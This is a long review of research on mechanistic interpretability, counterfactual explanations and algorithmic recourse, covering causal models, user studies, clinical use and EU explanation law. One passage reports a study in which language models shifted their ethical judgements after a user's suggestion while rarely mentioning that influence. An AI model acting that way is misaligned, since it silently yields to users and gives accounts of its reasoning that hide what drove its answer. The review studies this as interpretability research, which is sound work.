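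One approach first locates a part of the network that does the computation, then interprets it. The researchers listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the network's units and connections, and ran each one with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its values into 0s and 1s consistently with the units feeding into it. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent labellings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

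The other approach starts with the algorithm. With AND, OR and negation, there are 56 ways to write XOR in at most three layers of gates. The researchers tested two of them by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the outputs. The outputs matched perfectly for both algorithms, in a total of 159 different placements in the network. So editing hidden values, which distinguished the two hand-written programs, did not single out one algorithm here.

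This is possible because the investigator can choose which units, and which ranges of their values, represent an intermediate step, and the test doesn't require the algorithm to account for the remaining units. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules under which an explanation would have to cover every internal state or justify leaving it out. Preferring the smallest circuit still left them with more than one candidate. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each supports the predictions or changes somebody needs.

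The ambiguity got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search began with circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease stopped being significant beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their behaviour.

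For each input, the network carries out one definite sequence of arithmetic with known weights, but the tests leave open which simpler algorithm describes it. These counts are therefore of possible explanations, not of separate computations in the network. Many of the 45,543 explanations are also different labellings of the same units, and the four basic inputs provide little data to rule any of them out. The result is strong evidence that passing these tests doesn't establish a unique mechanism, but not that stricter tests would also fail to establish one.

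In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite mistake, inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. They studied five language models (networks that predict the next word or word fragment in a text) with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read a list of words in which a five-word sequence appeared twice, and had to predict the word that followed it the first time. The researchers drew the words from four frequency ranges in the training data, plus a mixed set. They ran a circuit search three times per model for each of these five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

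The circuits differed considerably, but word frequency accounted for little of the difference. In the largest model, pairs of circuits found using different words from the same frequency range shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for pairs from different ranges.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those the search had found for only one condition. On average, these additions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on that one, depending on the model. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

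They also checked that their circuit tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to copy a word from the text after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Disabling components confirmed that six of these networks relied on different parts for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected this. For the word-copying task, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, or specialisation within a single component. "One mechanism" in the title therefore somewhat overstates the finding, which is that there was no reliable evidence of several. The finding also doesn't identify the mechanism, since interchangeable circuits can have more than one interpretation.

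How investigators run a circuit can also make it seem to explain a behaviour that depends on connections outside it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### From a changed prompt to a changed activation

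Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, connect an input change, though not a minimal edit, to hidden values in larger language models. They gave two models stories about ethical conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong, with or without an added sentence in which the user suggests that the author was. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. In samples of 500 answers given after the suggestion, only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek explicitly mentioned it.

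A model's answers vary from run to run, which makes it hard to compare the model's internal values under two prompts. Im and colleagues therefore gave the model the same finished answer under both prompts and compared the probabilities it assigned to each next word or symbol. They then trained a small network to edit the model's hidden values about halfway through its layers, to make the probabilities under one prompt match those under the other.

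They trained this editing network in two ways. When they rewarded it for matching the output probabilities, it closed 47.8% of the gap between the two prompts for DeepSeek. When they rewarded it for reproducing the hidden values that the other prompt produces, it closed only 20.4% of the gap for DeepSeek and could even widen it for Gemma. The edits that best reproduced the behaviour therefore matched the model's real hidden values less closely.

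Im and colleagues therefore used the editing network only to suggest where to look. It picked out the words of the question and, surprisingly, filler such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. They then tested these positions by activation patching, copying in values that the model itself had computed under the other prompt. Patching the question and the filler together closed 16.2% of the gap for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. The patches they tried closed roughly two to eight times as much of the gap as patches at the same number of random positions. This is good evidence that these positions carry part of the suggestion's influence, at least for this one suggestion and these two models. More than four-fifths of the gap remained, so most of how the added sentence changes the answer is still unknown.

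## Why an edit that changes the prediction may not change the disease or the outcome

A doctor who knew every step the infection program takes to compute its score would still not know how acting on the explanation would affect the patient, because that depends on what causes what in the patient's body.

A patient with a marker of 1.5 and a temperature of 1.0 has a score of 2 × marker + temperature − 3 = 1, so lowering the temperature by just over 1 takes the score below the threshold of zero. A doctor can make this change in the patient as well as in the program's input. If a dose of paracetamol lowers the temperature by 1.1, the score drops to −0.1 and the program predicts "no infection", even though the bacteria are still there.

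The temperature and the marker are useful predictors because infection raises both, but they are effects of the disease, so no edit to them describes a cure. An antibiotic might cure the patient, and the temperature and the marker would then fall as a result, but the antibiotic isn't one of the inputs. The temperature edit is still useful because it shows the doctor that the program may miss an infection in someone who took paracetamol before coming to the hospital.

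Now suppose that the marker itself raises body temperature, and that in this patient the temperature falls by one unit for every unit the marker falls. A drug that lowers the marker by 0.33 then also lowers the temperature by 0.33. The score falls by 2 × 0.33 + 0.33, or about 1, which takes the patient to the decision boundary. The edit that held the temperature fixed required a marker change of 0.5, about half as much again, because it did not include the fall in temperature.

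The doctor can't infer such an effect from patient records, because markers and temperatures would also rise together if infection raised both and neither affected the other. This is called confounding. In that case, lowering the marker by 0.33 would leave the temperature at 1.0 and the score at about 0.33, and the program would still predict an infection. The experts also suspected confounding when a classifier linked eyeliner to low haemoglobin, since removing make-up would not be expected to treat anaemia.

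### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Medical researchers and economists also use the word "counterfactual", but for a different calculation. Shmueli and colleagues define a counterfactual as an if–then statement whose "if" part is untrue. They observe that researchers in causal inference choose the "if" part, such as a treatment, and estimate the outcome, while those in explainable AI choose the "then" part, the desired prediction, and search for inputs that produce it.

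| | Causal inference | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity sought | Difference between two outcomes | Changed input values |
| Usual level | Average over a group | One case |
| What the researcher alters | The model of the process | The data given to the classifier |
| Assumptions concern | How the world produced the data | The given classifier |
| Usual evaluation | Standard errors, significance, robustness tests | Feasibility, sparsity |

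In a study of job applications, researchers in causal inference might ask whether race affects the chance of an interview. A counterfactual explanation might instead show that mentioning Python on one applicant's résumé would have changed the prediction to "invite". An explanation can do well on every measure in the right-hand column without any evidence that the change would affect a real outcome.

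### From the nearest case to the cheapest action

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed finding advice by searching over actions and their consequences. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000, so a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would be enough. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance.

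To predict what a raise to $85,000 would do for this particular applicant, one uses a structural causal model in three steps:

1. *Abduction* works out what the equations leave unexplained about the applicant. The balance equals 30% of salary plus a personal amount. Since 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, the personal amount is $2,500.
2. *Action* replaces the equation for salary with the chosen value, $85,000.
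3. *Prediction* recomputes the other variables and keeps the personal amount. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

A $10,000 raise is therefore enough, whereas the edit that didn't account for saving required a $25,000 raise. Both features change, so the applicant ends up farther from the starting point than with the $5,000 edit to the balance alone, but has to bring about only one of the changes. By the researchers' measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as saving the extra $5,000. That measure divides each change by the range of the feature, which may have little to do with how hard it is to get a raise.

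Karimi and colleagues prove that the action requiring the least effort under a known causal model never takes more effort than one copied from a counterfactual explanation, because the search covers all feasible actions, including the copied one. For 50 people from a German credit dataset whom the classifier had rated as risky, copied actions took on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. These figures show how much the assumed causal model affects the advice, but not whether that model is right, since the researchers assumed which features affect which and fitted the equations by linear regression.

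Downstream effects can also offset the benefit of an edit. In another of their examples, a team wants to increase the yield of a rice paddy, and an explanation recommends a higher site. If every 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by 1°C, the move may not change the predicted yield. Someone who carries out an edit is certain to reach the edited case only if the changed features don't affect any others. Otherwise, the person also has to hold the affected features constant, which may be expensive or impossible.

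The equations must also describe how people act. The standard intervention overrides a variable's usual causes, but many actions only add to or subtract from what those causes produce. An applicant who borrows money from relatives still saves part of each salary. Paracetamol likewise lowers the temperature that the infection produces, but the fever can return if the infection gets worse. People can change other features only indirectly. Nobody can set a credit score, for example, but it may improve when savings increase.

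### When the causal model is only partly known

The three steps require the true equations, which people rarely have. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that without those equations nobody can in general guarantee that an action with downstream effects will change the prediction, however much data there is, even if it comes from randomised experiments.

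Suppose half the patients in a trial have a fever the next day, whether or not they took a certain drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may prevent every fever that would have occurred and cause one in everyone else. The trial results are the same either way. But a patient who took the drug and has a fever would have had one anyway in the first case, and would have been well without the drug in the second. The researchers' proof uses two models that agree on all observations and experiments but give different answers for one individual.

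They offer two ways to choose an action despite this uncertainty. One averages over many possible equations, assuming that unexplained influences simply add to each variable and follow a bell curve. The other drops that assumption and estimates the action's average effect among people who match the applicant on every feature the action can't affect. Both methods make the change somewhat larger than the estimate requires, to leave a margin for error.

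The researchers tested these methods on artificial loan data with seven variables, where they knew the true equations and so could check the results. When the lender used a logistic regression, actions based on fitted linear equations changed the prediction for only 19% of applicants. The probabilistic methods succeeded for 93% to 100%, but required changes that were 8% to 54% larger. Part of their advantage came from the safety margin, because success rates fell when the researchers reduced it. The linear approach did much better when the lender used a random forest, working for 94% of applicants.

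Both methods still assume that the analyst knows which variables affect which, and that no unmeasured variable affects two of the features. The second assumption is false for the infection program, because infection affects both the marker and the temperature, and it is unmeasured, since otherwise the doctor wouldn't need a prediction. An analyst who modelled only the two inputs could mistake the correlation between them for an effect of one on the other, and recommend the marker change of 0.33, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

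### A better decision or a better outcome

All the methods described so far aim to change the prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call this acceptance and distinguish it from improvement, which is a change in the real state that the classifier is meant to predict. In their example, a hospital has no test results for its visitors, so it admits those whom a model rates as unlikely to have Covid. Cough drops ease the symptoms and may get a visitor admitted, but the visitor is just as infectious. Even a method that models the causal links among the inputs can recommend cough drops, because it selects actions by their effect on the prediction.

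Improvement-focused recourse adds the true outcome *Y* to the causal model. It searches for the cheapest action *a* that satisfies

*P*(*Y* = 1 after the action | *a*, the person's features) ≥ γ

where *Y* = 1 is the good outcome and γ is a chosen level of confidence. Since changing an effect of *Y* can't change *Y*, the search considers only causes. In the Covid example it would recommend vaccination.

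The person also wants to be accepted, and under some conditions a high chance of the good outcome makes acceptance likely. Suppose an action gives a group of similar people a 95% chance of the good outcome, their average score afterwards is also 0.95, and the classifier accepts scores above 0.5. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most 0.5, so if a share η of the group is accepted, the average score is at most η + 0.5 × (1 − η). An average of 0.95 therefore requires η to be at least 0.9. König and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's average score matches the chance of improvement if the action changes only causes of the outcome, there are no hidden common causes, and the training data covers cases like the new ones.

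In simulations comparing three methods, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse improved almost nobody's true outcome when people could easily change an effect of that outcome. Both methods recommended that would-be programmers add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site where people publish code. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort and is a disadvantage for applicants who only want the job. The simulations gave this method correct causal knowledge, so they don't show how it would perform with a mistaken causal model.

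Applicants have a practical reason to improve the actual outcome, because that improvement should still count under a more accurate future classifier. A lender or employer that promises to honour changes that improve nothing has made what König and colleagues call "a binding commitment to misclassification". They accept that gaming a classifier may be justified if its task is morally questionable.

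They also separate recourse from contesting a decision. Suppose an event refuses someone entry because a classifier associates their country of origin with Covid. An explanation that mentions the country is useless as advice, but the person needs it to object to the decision. Improvement-focused recourse would leave the country out. A method that gives good advice about the world may therefore be a poor way to find out what the classifier depends on.

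### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. Suppose a company learns from past applicants that GitHub activity indicates programming skill, and tells rejected applicants to increase theirs. Many of them install a tool that posts automatic updates. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so when the company retrains its model, the applicants who followed the advice may be rejected again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines when this happens.

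They trace the problem to two sources. One is advice to change an effect of the outcome, as with GitHub activity. The other is less obvious and can undermine even advice to change a true cause. In their example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it accepts everyone with a degree. Among applicants without a degree, GitHub activity identifies exactly who is qualified, so the company rejects only those with no activity.

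If all the rejected applicants then get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified, because they tend to be less able to work independently than other graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the share of qualified applicants among those with degrees falls to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects them all. The degree helped some people, but by using GitHub activity, the company had selected a group that benefited less, and the new model can't tell them apart from other graduates.

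König and colleagues proved that advice restricted to causes stays valid if the unobserved influences on a person change independently between applications. It also stays valid under some common forms of the equations, such as those in which unobserved influences are added to each variable. They then simulated six settings, including one based on data about college grades, and retrained the model on data of which a third came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse. With improvement-focused recourse, the acceptance rate stayed the same in all six settings.

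The size of the drop depends on the design of the simulations. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change, so the methods that could recommend changing it did. Real applicants might ignore the advice or follow only part of it. The simulations are good evidence that the problem can be severe, but not of how often it occurs.

### Targets for preventing diabetes

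As with rejected applicants, advice based on a counterfactual can fail patients at risk of a disease, but for patients it can fail even if the model is not retrained. Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022), in *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations for type 2*, used counterfactual explanations to set personal targets for preventing type 2 diabetes. They used Canadian primary care records of 2,791 people who later developed the disease and 2,791 who did not. For each person, they averaged measurements of blood sugar, blood pressure, body mass index (BMI) and blood fats taken at least a year before the diagnosis or the last recorded visit.

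Their classifier draws closed regions around the high-risk and low-risk patients and leaves some people unclassified. The standard version put 59% of test patients in the correct region. To obtain more cautious targets, the researchers shrank the low-risk region until it contained fewer than 8% of the training patients who later developed diabetes. For each high-risk patient, the program then chose the nearest of 10,000 points sampled from the low-risk region. It kept age and sex fixed and could not remove an existing diagnosis of high blood pressure.

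The search by Lenatti and colleagues minimised the distance between each patient and the target, not the patient's chance of developing diabetes. They report that every target belonged to the low-risk class, but the search considered only points in that region. A second classifier told the targets from real high-risk patients with 97% accuracy. This confirms that the two sets differ, though the classifier may have partly been detecting that the targets are artificial.

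Seven clinicians also judged some of the targets. All seven agreed that the targets for a 63-year-old woman with high blood pressure were reasonable. Those targets lowered her fasting blood sugar from 6.2 to 4.5 mmol/L and her BMI from 28.7 to 25, but they also lowered her HDL, often called good cholesterol, from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L. The researchers give more than 1.3 as optimal for women and associate low HDL with diabetes. Agreement among clinicians is therefore weak evidence that each part of a target is sound. The sampling may have contributed to the error, because 10,000 points spread over seven adjustable measurements amount to fewer than four levels of each.

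A search that treats related measurements as independent can set inconsistent targets, as it did for a 55-year-old man. His targets kept LDL and HDL cholesterol the same and lowered triglycerides, but raised total cholesterol from 5.9 to 6.2 mmol/L. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, HDL and a part that rises with triglycerides, so it should have fallen slightly. Three of the seven clinicians disagreed with the man's targets, mainly because they doubted that reducing his BMI from 44.1 to 40 would be enough to help.

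Even a consistent set of targets doesn't specify how to reach them. Exercise, a new diet and the drug metformin can all lower blood sugar, but they may not affect the disease in the same way. Because doctors also use blood sugar to diagnose diabetes, a drug could delay the diagnosis by lowering the measurement without slowing the disease, much as paracetamol hides an infection from the program.

In a trial, researchers would have to randomly assign high-risk patients to the personal targets or to ordinary preventive advice, give both groups similar support, and count who develops diabetes. They could not use the classifier's score as the outcome. If patients took drugs that lower blood sugar, the researchers would need to retest them after they stopped taking the drugs. The trial would show whether the personal targets work better than ordinary advice, but not whether they are the smallest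 changes that would have worked. Lenatti and colleagues leave both clinical validation and causal relationships between the features to future work. Edited retinal photographs meant to motivate patients would need similar evidence before anyone could present them as forecasts.

### Image generators with causal assumptions

Some image methods try to address this problem by building a causal model into the generator. Researchers list attributes such as age or disease, draw arrows from causes to effects, and train networks to act as the equations that link them. To edit a photograph, the program follows the same three steps as for the loan applicant: it infers the details that the attributes don't explain, sets one attribute, and redraws the image with all the effects of that change.

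The result of an edit depends on which causal arrows the researchers assume. The X-ray classifier described earlier responds only to a hospital's letter in the corner and ignores the haze in the lungs. If the researchers assume that sicker patients go to that hospital, so that haze leads to the letter, adding haze also brightens the letter and can flip the prediction. If they assume instead that a separate factor accounts for both, adding haze changes neither the letter nor the prediction. The same X-rays can fit both causal models, so training on more of them would make the counterfactual images sharper without showing which arrows are right.

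Other methods use causal knowledge as a penalty. One, by Mahajan and colleagues (2019), penalises edits in which a feature departs from the value its structural equation gives. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera object that any direct action on a feature causes such a departure, so the penalty favours changes to features that have no causes in the model. These often include age and birthplace, which people can't change at will.

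Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, present CECAS, a method that needs no list of attributes. It assumes that an image comes from two independent sets of factors, causal ones that determine the label and spurious ones that don't. An autoencoder splits the classifier's internal features into these two parts, and a second classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone. The edit starts as an adversarial attack, which a diffusion model cleans up. The method penalizes any edit that changes the second classifier's output.

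The method involves no interventions, so its causal content rests on the assumed independence and on how the autoencoder is trained. The independence assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the method. If spurious factors were independent of everything that determines the label, they could not predict it in an unselected sample, as real shortcuts do, and the second classifier would have nothing to learn. The autoencoder is also trained to give the "causal" part a strong influence on the label, so a reliable shortcut such as the hospital's letter could end up in that part.

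Qiao and colleagues evaluate the edits mainly by the usual measures, such as how often they flip the prediction and how realistic the images look. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, CECAS flipped 97.9% of predictions, compared with 77.5% for ACE, and its images were more realistic. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to rate the images, partly on whether the changes looked causally relevant. These tests don't establish that the autoencoder separated causes from shortcuts. A better test would plant a shortcut in the images and check which part of the autoencoder's representation encodes it.

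The flip rate fell as the researchers increased the penalty. They infer that shortcuts had produced many of the earlier flips, and regard the edits found under a stronger penalty as more faithful to causal features. For an audit, though, the lost flips matter most. When ACE made young women look older, it sometimes added dark patches to their chins, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the link between beards and age in photographs of men. The patches may be a sign that the classifier uses beards to judge age. CECAS avoids them by discouraging the change, but it doesn't alter the classifier. An auditor could learn more by running the search with and without the penalty, then separately testing each feature that appears only without it.

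## How patients, applicants and clinicians read counterfactual explanations

Psychological research gives reason to expect that people will infer a cause from a counterfactual statement. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, describe earlier research by McCloy and Byrne about a runner who lost a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue. People blamed the painkiller more when they knew of an alternative without this side effect than when the alternative also caused fatigue, because in the second case the runner would have been tired either way. People thus judge causes partly by imagining what would have happened otherwise. A counterfactual explanation gives them such a comparison directly, but the outcome that changes is a prediction.

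### Advice about an office plant

Tešić and Hahn tested whether readers apply this comparison to the world by asking 93 people online to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. They made up an AI system that predicts salaries from nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, could plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as expensive clothes or a penthouse flat, are more likely to result from a high salary, and an office plant seems irrelevant.

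A control group of 30 people heard nothing about AI. A prediction group of 31 learned that the system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group of 32 also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted at least £30,000. Everyone then rated, on scales from 0 to 100, whether they expected employees with an office plant to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of raising his salary.

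The explanation group recommended the changes more strongly than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. But it did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the prediction group did. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed people's beliefs about what causes a high salary, and that a higher opinion of the factors' predictive power can't explain the change. Recommendations about a degree and the choice between public and private sector did not differ significantly between groups, perhaps because they were already high. The effect therefore came from factors such as clothes and plants, where the advice was least justified.

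The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers, and the researchers considered the sample too small. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference in the predictor ratings is weak evidence that there was none. Also, only the explanation group knew that each factor was enough to flip the prediction, and in which direction. We can't tell how much of the effect comes from the counterfactual wording, because no fourth group read a plain statement that the system predicts higher salaries for people with office plants.

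### A warning about correlation

In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn used the same three groups but gave half of each group a warning. In the explanation group, the warning was that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were also about correlations. Participants who got the warning saw it on its own page and again before the questions.

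Without the warning, the explanation group again made the strongest recommendations. The warning significantly weakened their recommendations, which then no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. It had no significant effect on the other groups, or on anyone's ratings of how well the factors predict salary.

This is good evidence that a short, explicit warning reduces the misreading, at least for a few minutes, but it may not remove it. The prediction group's recommendations differed from the control group's, so matching the prediction group doesn't mean that people returned to what they would have believed without the system. Participants who had just read the warning twice might also have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. A bank's customer might read the warning once and act on the explanation months later.

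The warning seemed to weaken recommendations for almost every factor. Someone seeking advice needs to know that a degree is a more promising investment than an office plant, and the warning was too general to convey this. More specific warnings, such as those on explanation cards, still need a similar test.

Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as much influence in unfamiliar domains as in familiar ones, because people may start with weaker beliefs about which factors matter. Most patients know less about inflammation markers than about salaries, so medical explanations could be riskier, but the experiments don't test this. Tešić and Hahn also suggest that counterfactuals that change several features at once might influence beliefs less, although readers would need longer to understand them.

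### Non-experts and chest X-rays

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) studied what people learn about a classifier from edited images. They tested 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. The classifier distinguished healthy lungs from lungs with the cloudy patches typical of pneumonia, and it classified 91.7% of test images correctly.

To make the edits, the researchers trained one generator to turn healthy X-rays into diseased ones and another to do the reverse. They penalised both whenever the classifier didn't give the edited image the new label. With this penalty, 94.7% of edits flipped the prediction, compared with 37.8% without it. The researchers made the edits stronger than necessary so that non-experts could see the change. They acknowledge that experts might find such edits exaggerated.

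Each participant saw either edited images or heatmaps from one of two established methods, LIME and LRP. For each of 12 X-rays, participants could move a slider that gradually turned the original into the edited image or overlaid the heatmap. They gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw that answer. The researchers had chosen the X-rays so that the classifier misdiagnosed half of them. The table shows how far the edited-image group outscored each heatmap group, in standard deviations.

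| Measure | Lead over LRP | Lead over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | Not significant |

Participants who saw LIME heatmaps trusted the system about as much as those who saw edited images, although they understood it less well by both measures. Mertes and colleagues suggest that this trust may not have been justified. Measuring trust is therefore a poor substitute for testing understanding. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the three kinds of explanation was better than none.

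The large lead in predicting the classifier's answers may have arisen because participants saw the explanation while predicting, and the edits were designed to reverse the classifier's answer. If the slider made the lungs cloudier, the original answer was almost certainly "healthy". Participants needed to know only that cloudy lungs suggest pneumonia, which they would soon learn from the feedback after each X-ray. A heatmap that marks important regions does not give this clue.

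*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* describes four experiments that avoid this problem. Participants first saw a series of cases with the AI system's decision and an explanation for each, and rated how helpful the explanations were. They then had to predict the system's decisions in new cases with no information about those decisions, for example whether it would judge a person to be over or under a limit. The researchers could therefore compare how helpful the explanations seemed with how much they helped participants predict decisions.

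Mertes and colleagues also used a measure of understanding that doesn't reveal the answer in this way. After the prediction task, participants described in their own words what they thought the classifier relied on, and two annotators gave points for mentioning cloudiness or clarity. Participants who saw heatmaps often named the spine, the heart or the abdomen instead. The researchers assumed that the classifier used cloudiness, since the training labels were based on it, but they did not test this by changing cloudiness alone.

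Their generators also learned from real X-rays of healthy and diseased lungs. If a classifier had relied on a hospital's letter in the corner of the image, the generators might still have added cloudy patches along with the letter. Participants would then probably have mentioned the patches, and the annotators would have given them full marks. A stronger study would plant a shortcut feature in the training images and count how many participants find it.

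### Clinicians and wrong predictions

Few studies appear to have measured whether counterfactual explanations change doctors' diagnoses or help them notice a classifier's mistakes. The ophthalmologists who judged edited retinal images, for example, were not deciding whether to accept a prediction. Recent research on clinicians mostly covers AI explanations in general or formats other than counterfactuals.

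Doctors' overall accuracy alone can't show whether an explanation helps them. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 patients right. A doctor who always agrees with it also gets 80 right and catches none of its 20 mistakes. Another doctor catches 10 of the mistakes but wrongly overrules 10 correct predictions, and so also gets 80 right. A study therefore has to include wrong predictions and report separately how doctors respond to them.

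The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI system with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a more encouraging study that varied whether the system's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones than clinicians who saw none. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports a similar benefit for lay readers of radiology reports. In some tasks that both the readers and the AI system had got wrong, the explanation for the wrong prediction led readers to the right answer.

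Results for one explanation format may not carry over to another. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual case than with those based on general prototypes, but were largely unaware of the format's influence. The paper also cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. Asking doctors whether they like or trust counterfactual images therefore won't reveal how the images affect their decisions.

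Information that makes a prediction look more certain can also make decisions worse. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. When the system displayed high confidence scores, the professionals trusted it more, relied on it too much and made less accurate diagnoses.

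A realistic edit might reassure doctors in the same way. A radiologist who sees a lung turn white may accept a pneumonia prediction from a classifier that responds only to the hospital's letter on the X-ray. Researchers could test this by randomly giving radiologists either the prediction alone or the prediction with an edited image. The test would have to include healthy patients whose X-rays carry the letter and patients with pneumonia whose X-rays don't.

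### What the law requires

Two European Union laws give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. One of them, the GDPR, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union said the purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The judges left it to the national court to decide whether it is enough to tell people how changes in their data would have changed the result.

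A single counterfactual edit, given on its own, would probably fall short of what the judges describe. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with £15,000 more income. She doesn't learn that the lender also used her address, so she can't object to its use. A list of the data used, with a statement of how changes in each item would affect the result, would come closer.

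The explanation must also match the assessment the company actually made. Dun & Bradstreet had told the Austrian customer that it weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit, but its assessment led to a refusal. The judges held that the company must explain this discrepancy if the national court confirms it. A counterfactual computed from a simplified copy of the classifier could fail for the same reason if the copy and the original disagree about the applicant.

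An applicant usually can't run the classifier to check what she is told. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The authority or court might then be able to check the counterfactual for her.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues explain that it covers decisions an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only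 where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Unlike the GDPR right, it can cover decisions in which a human takes part. But a diagnostic classifier that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so Article 86 doesn't give this right to the patients it is used on.

Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change that date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that dates the amendment doesn't address remain the same. However, the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk. Because Article 86 depends on that classification, people may be unable in practice to use the right it grants before then.

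Some may have to wait longer, because the amended Act generally exempts a high-risk system already in use before the new date unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A counterfactual alone would not satisfy Article 86, because it leaves out the system's role in the decision. Suppose a loan officer sees an applicant's score, reads her file and refuses the loan. The bank tells the applicant that her score would have passed with $10,000 more in her account. She still doesn't know whether the officer followed the score automatically or would have refused her anyway because of something else in the file.

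## Counterfactuals that language models write about their own predictions

A language model can serve as a classifier. For example, a doctor can describe a patient and ask whether the patient has heart disease, and the model answers yes or no. The doctor can then ask what would have to be different for the model to give the opposite answer, and the model will write an edited description of the patient.

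The search methods described earlier run the classifier on many candidate edits and return one that flips the prediction. A language model can write what looks like the same kind of counterfactual explanation for its own prediction, but it normally does so without a search, so the model hasn't been run on the edited input and the edit hasn't been compared with smaller ones. The edit is therefore a guess about how the model would answer, and it may not change the prediction.

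### Testing the edit in a fresh conversation

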